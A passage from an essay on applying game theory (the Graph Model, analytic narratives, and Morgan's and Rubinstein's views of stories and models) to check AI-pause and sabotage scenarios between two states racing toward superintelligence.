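A situation is an equilibrium under a test if it is stable for every player. Here is the check on B in the pause story, starting from a joint pause:

| Test | Cheap sabotage | Costly sabotage | Costly sabotage, but A can race |
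|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | fails | fails | fails |
| General metarationality | passes | passes | passes |
| Sequential stability | passes | fails | passes |

The pause fails Nash stability in every case because that test doesn't let A respond. With costly sabotage, the pause passes general metarationality because A could punish B, but fails sequential stability because A wouldn't want to. This reproduces the results about empty threats without using numbers. Symmetric metarationality would matter if B could escape the punishment by rebuilding its project after an attack and finishing it.

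To avoid ranking hundreds of situations by hand, coders commonly list what a player cares about in order of importance. A might care most about preventing B from having a superintelligence alone, then about avoiding war, then about continuing its own research. Any situation that meets the first goal ranks above every situation that doesn't, and the later goals break ties. This can be too rigid, because it means A would accept any war to keep B from building a superintelligence alone.

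But without numbers, the Graph Model can't deal with gambles. When A loses little by sabotaging, the joint pause is sequentially stable whether A detects 10 per cent of secret projects or 90 per cent, although the earlier calculation put the threshold at 38 per cent. Sequential stability also counts any response that A prefers to doing nothing as a deterrent, even if A has a better response that wouldn't deter B. The Graph Model is probably best used for a first pass through a complicated scenario. If the result depends on chance, such as whether inspectors find something, the coder needs numbers for that part.

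### Analytic narratives and their critics

All these repairs make the game more like the story. Social scientists have argued for decades about how close the two can get. In *Analytic Narratives*, Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Weingast each combined a historical account with a model of the choices in it, though Levi's model was informal.

Greif's chapter on medieval Genoa tries to explain why the city's powerful clans lived in peace until 1164 and then fought a civil war for 30 years, although the political rules had not changed. In Greif's model, as Mongin explains it, each clan was tempted to seize control of the city, and the others spent money on deterring it. While the German emperor threatened Genoa, control was worth less because whoever held the city would also have to pay for its defence. The clans could therefore spend less on deterring each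 other and more on trade.

From 1194 an outsider called the podestà governed the city, and peace returned. Greif explains the peace with two threats that nobody had to carry out. If one clan attacked another and the victim fought back, the podestà would help the victim. If the victim didn't fight back, the podestà would side with the attacker. Each clan therefore expected a victim to fight back with the podestà's help, so none attacked.

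In *Rational Choice History*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) called the project a case of excessive ambition. He objected, among other things, that people often don't act rationally, that the studies had too little direct evidence of what the actors believed and intended, and that they treated groups as if they were individuals. His later book *Explaining social behavior* goes further and compares some models of this kind to science fiction about ideally rational agents, "who have never existed and never will".

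Bates and his co-authors replied to Elster in the same journal. They wrote a second reply, *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (Bates, Greif and colleagues, 2000), to three other reviewers, and in it they admitted that they had an approach more than a method. They advised researchers to avoid off-the-shelf games such as the prisoner's dilemma, to find out what the actors thought would happen if things went wrong, and to go back and forth between the model and the evidence. They also advised researchers to discard a model if they have to appeal too often to forces outside it.

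Bates and colleagues also argued that drama can hide a missing explanation. In 1854 Democratic leaders gave in to the South and repealed the Missouri Compromise, a disastrous mistake for their party. Historians, they say, describe late-night secret meetings but never ask why the leaders gave in. AI scenarios have plenty of scenes like this, and a tense White House meeting can easily take the place of a reason for the decision made there.

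Elster's objection about evidence seems the strongest. Even Mongin, who is sympathetic, notes that the sparse records from Genoa contain no independent support for one of Greif's central assumptions, that clans weighed the benefits of control against the cost of defending the city. A scenario writer can fill such gaps by stating what a character believes, but this only helps to show that the story is consistent. Whether real officials would hold those beliefs remains just as uncertain. There is some evidence on how well such games predict decisions, and most of it is discouraging.

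The objection to treating a group as a single player is also fair, but not decisive. Hédoin (2017) argues that analytic narratives support a non-individualistic account of institutions, which helps to answer it. How well the assumption holds depends on the group, and a clan that kept its identity for a century may fit it better than a government that changes every four years.

Another worry is that a model makes history look inevitable. Bates and colleagues answer this with the example of England's revolution of 1688. If King James II had been sure that the elite would remove him, he would not have tried to reshape Parliament, and if the elite had been sure of losing, they would not have revolted. The revolution required both sides to be uncertain about who would win. A game can include that uncertainty, as the games with hidden types do, but a two-by-two table usually doesn't.

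A custom-built game fits its story better than a standard one, but a coder who is free to choose every part of it can make it fit anything. Zagare used one basic game for several crises before the First World War, which gave him more chances to be wrong. In that game, the threatened ally can switch sides and join its challenger. This was plausible for France in 1905–1906 but, as Mongin points out, hardly for France in July 1914. Someone who builds a custom game for the pause story could also test it on an old arms treaty. If the game predicts that a treaty that lasted decades would collapse in a year, something is probably wrong with the game.

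### Does the prisoner's dilemma need a story?

In her chapter *The curious case of the prisoner's dilemma* (Morgan 2007), the historian of economics Mary Morgan argues that the game's story connects the numbers to a situation and also supports the solution. She questions the idea that the game comes first and the story is decoration. *Model Situations, Typical Cases, and Exemplary Narratives* (Morgan 2012) describes the prisoners as two "thin" characters in a small model world.

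Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, agree with Morgan that a game needs a story before it can represent anything, but think she neglects the theory. The theory provides several solution concepts, such as Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection, and the story gives the analyst a reason to choose one. They conclude that game theory is a set of tools for particular situations, not a universal theory of rationality.

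A reader who didn't know what the rows and columns stood for could still work out that building is dominant in the build-or-pause table at a 5 per cent risk. But the reader couldn't tell whether the two sides choose once or every year, whether they can talk, or whether one sees the other's move before choosing. These details matter because the same payoffs can support a lasting pause if the players are patient and choose every year.

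The sabotage game shows why a menu of equilibria is useful. When sabotage lowers the saboteur's own payoff, the game has two Nash equilibria. An analyst would expect the one where B cheats, because A decides after B in the story. If A had already given a commander orders it couldn't withdraw, the analyst would expect the other equilibrium. The story matters even more in a stag hunt, where a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria.

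This supports Morgan's view wherever the result depends on timing or on which equilibrium people expect. It also creates a risk that a writer who uses the story to choose the solution will choose the one that gives the story's ending. Mongin sensibly suggests that historians shouldn't choose between equilibria using the same facts that the game is meant to explain. In the pause story, a writer could justify expecting a joint pause by citing an earlier treaty that the two states had kept, but not by citing the fact that the pause held.

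### Games as models of what people think

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), the economist Ariel Rubinstein abandons prediction as a goal and treats game theory as an abstract study of the concepts people use to reason about conflict. In his view, a good model is realistic if it captures how people perceive a situation, including the factors they consider relevant.

Rubinstein mainly objects to treating a "strategy" as just a player's plan of action. A strategy also specifies what the player would do after breaking that plan, which a plan doesn't need to include. In the three-move sabotage game, for example, if B intends to comply, it doesn't need to plan whether it would retaliate against sabotage. But its strategy has to specify this, because A's decision whether to sabotage depends on it. He therefore holds that an equilibrium strategy also describes the considerations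 that make the plan a good one, including what other players expect.

To find out whether A would sabotage, an analyst should look at what A's officials think B would do. B's secret war plans matter only if A knows about them. If A's generals believe that B would retaliate, A's threat of sabotage is empty, even if they are wrong about B.

Rubinstein's view fits checking stories better than it fits forecasting, since a story is largely about what its characters think. But it doesn't separate games from the facts as completely as he suggests. Researchers could test the claim "A's officials see this as a stag hunt" by interviewing officials or watching them in an exercise. If a game models how people perceive a situation, an analyst also has to ask whose perception it is. Using a single table for A and B assumes that they see the same game, which is a bold assumption.
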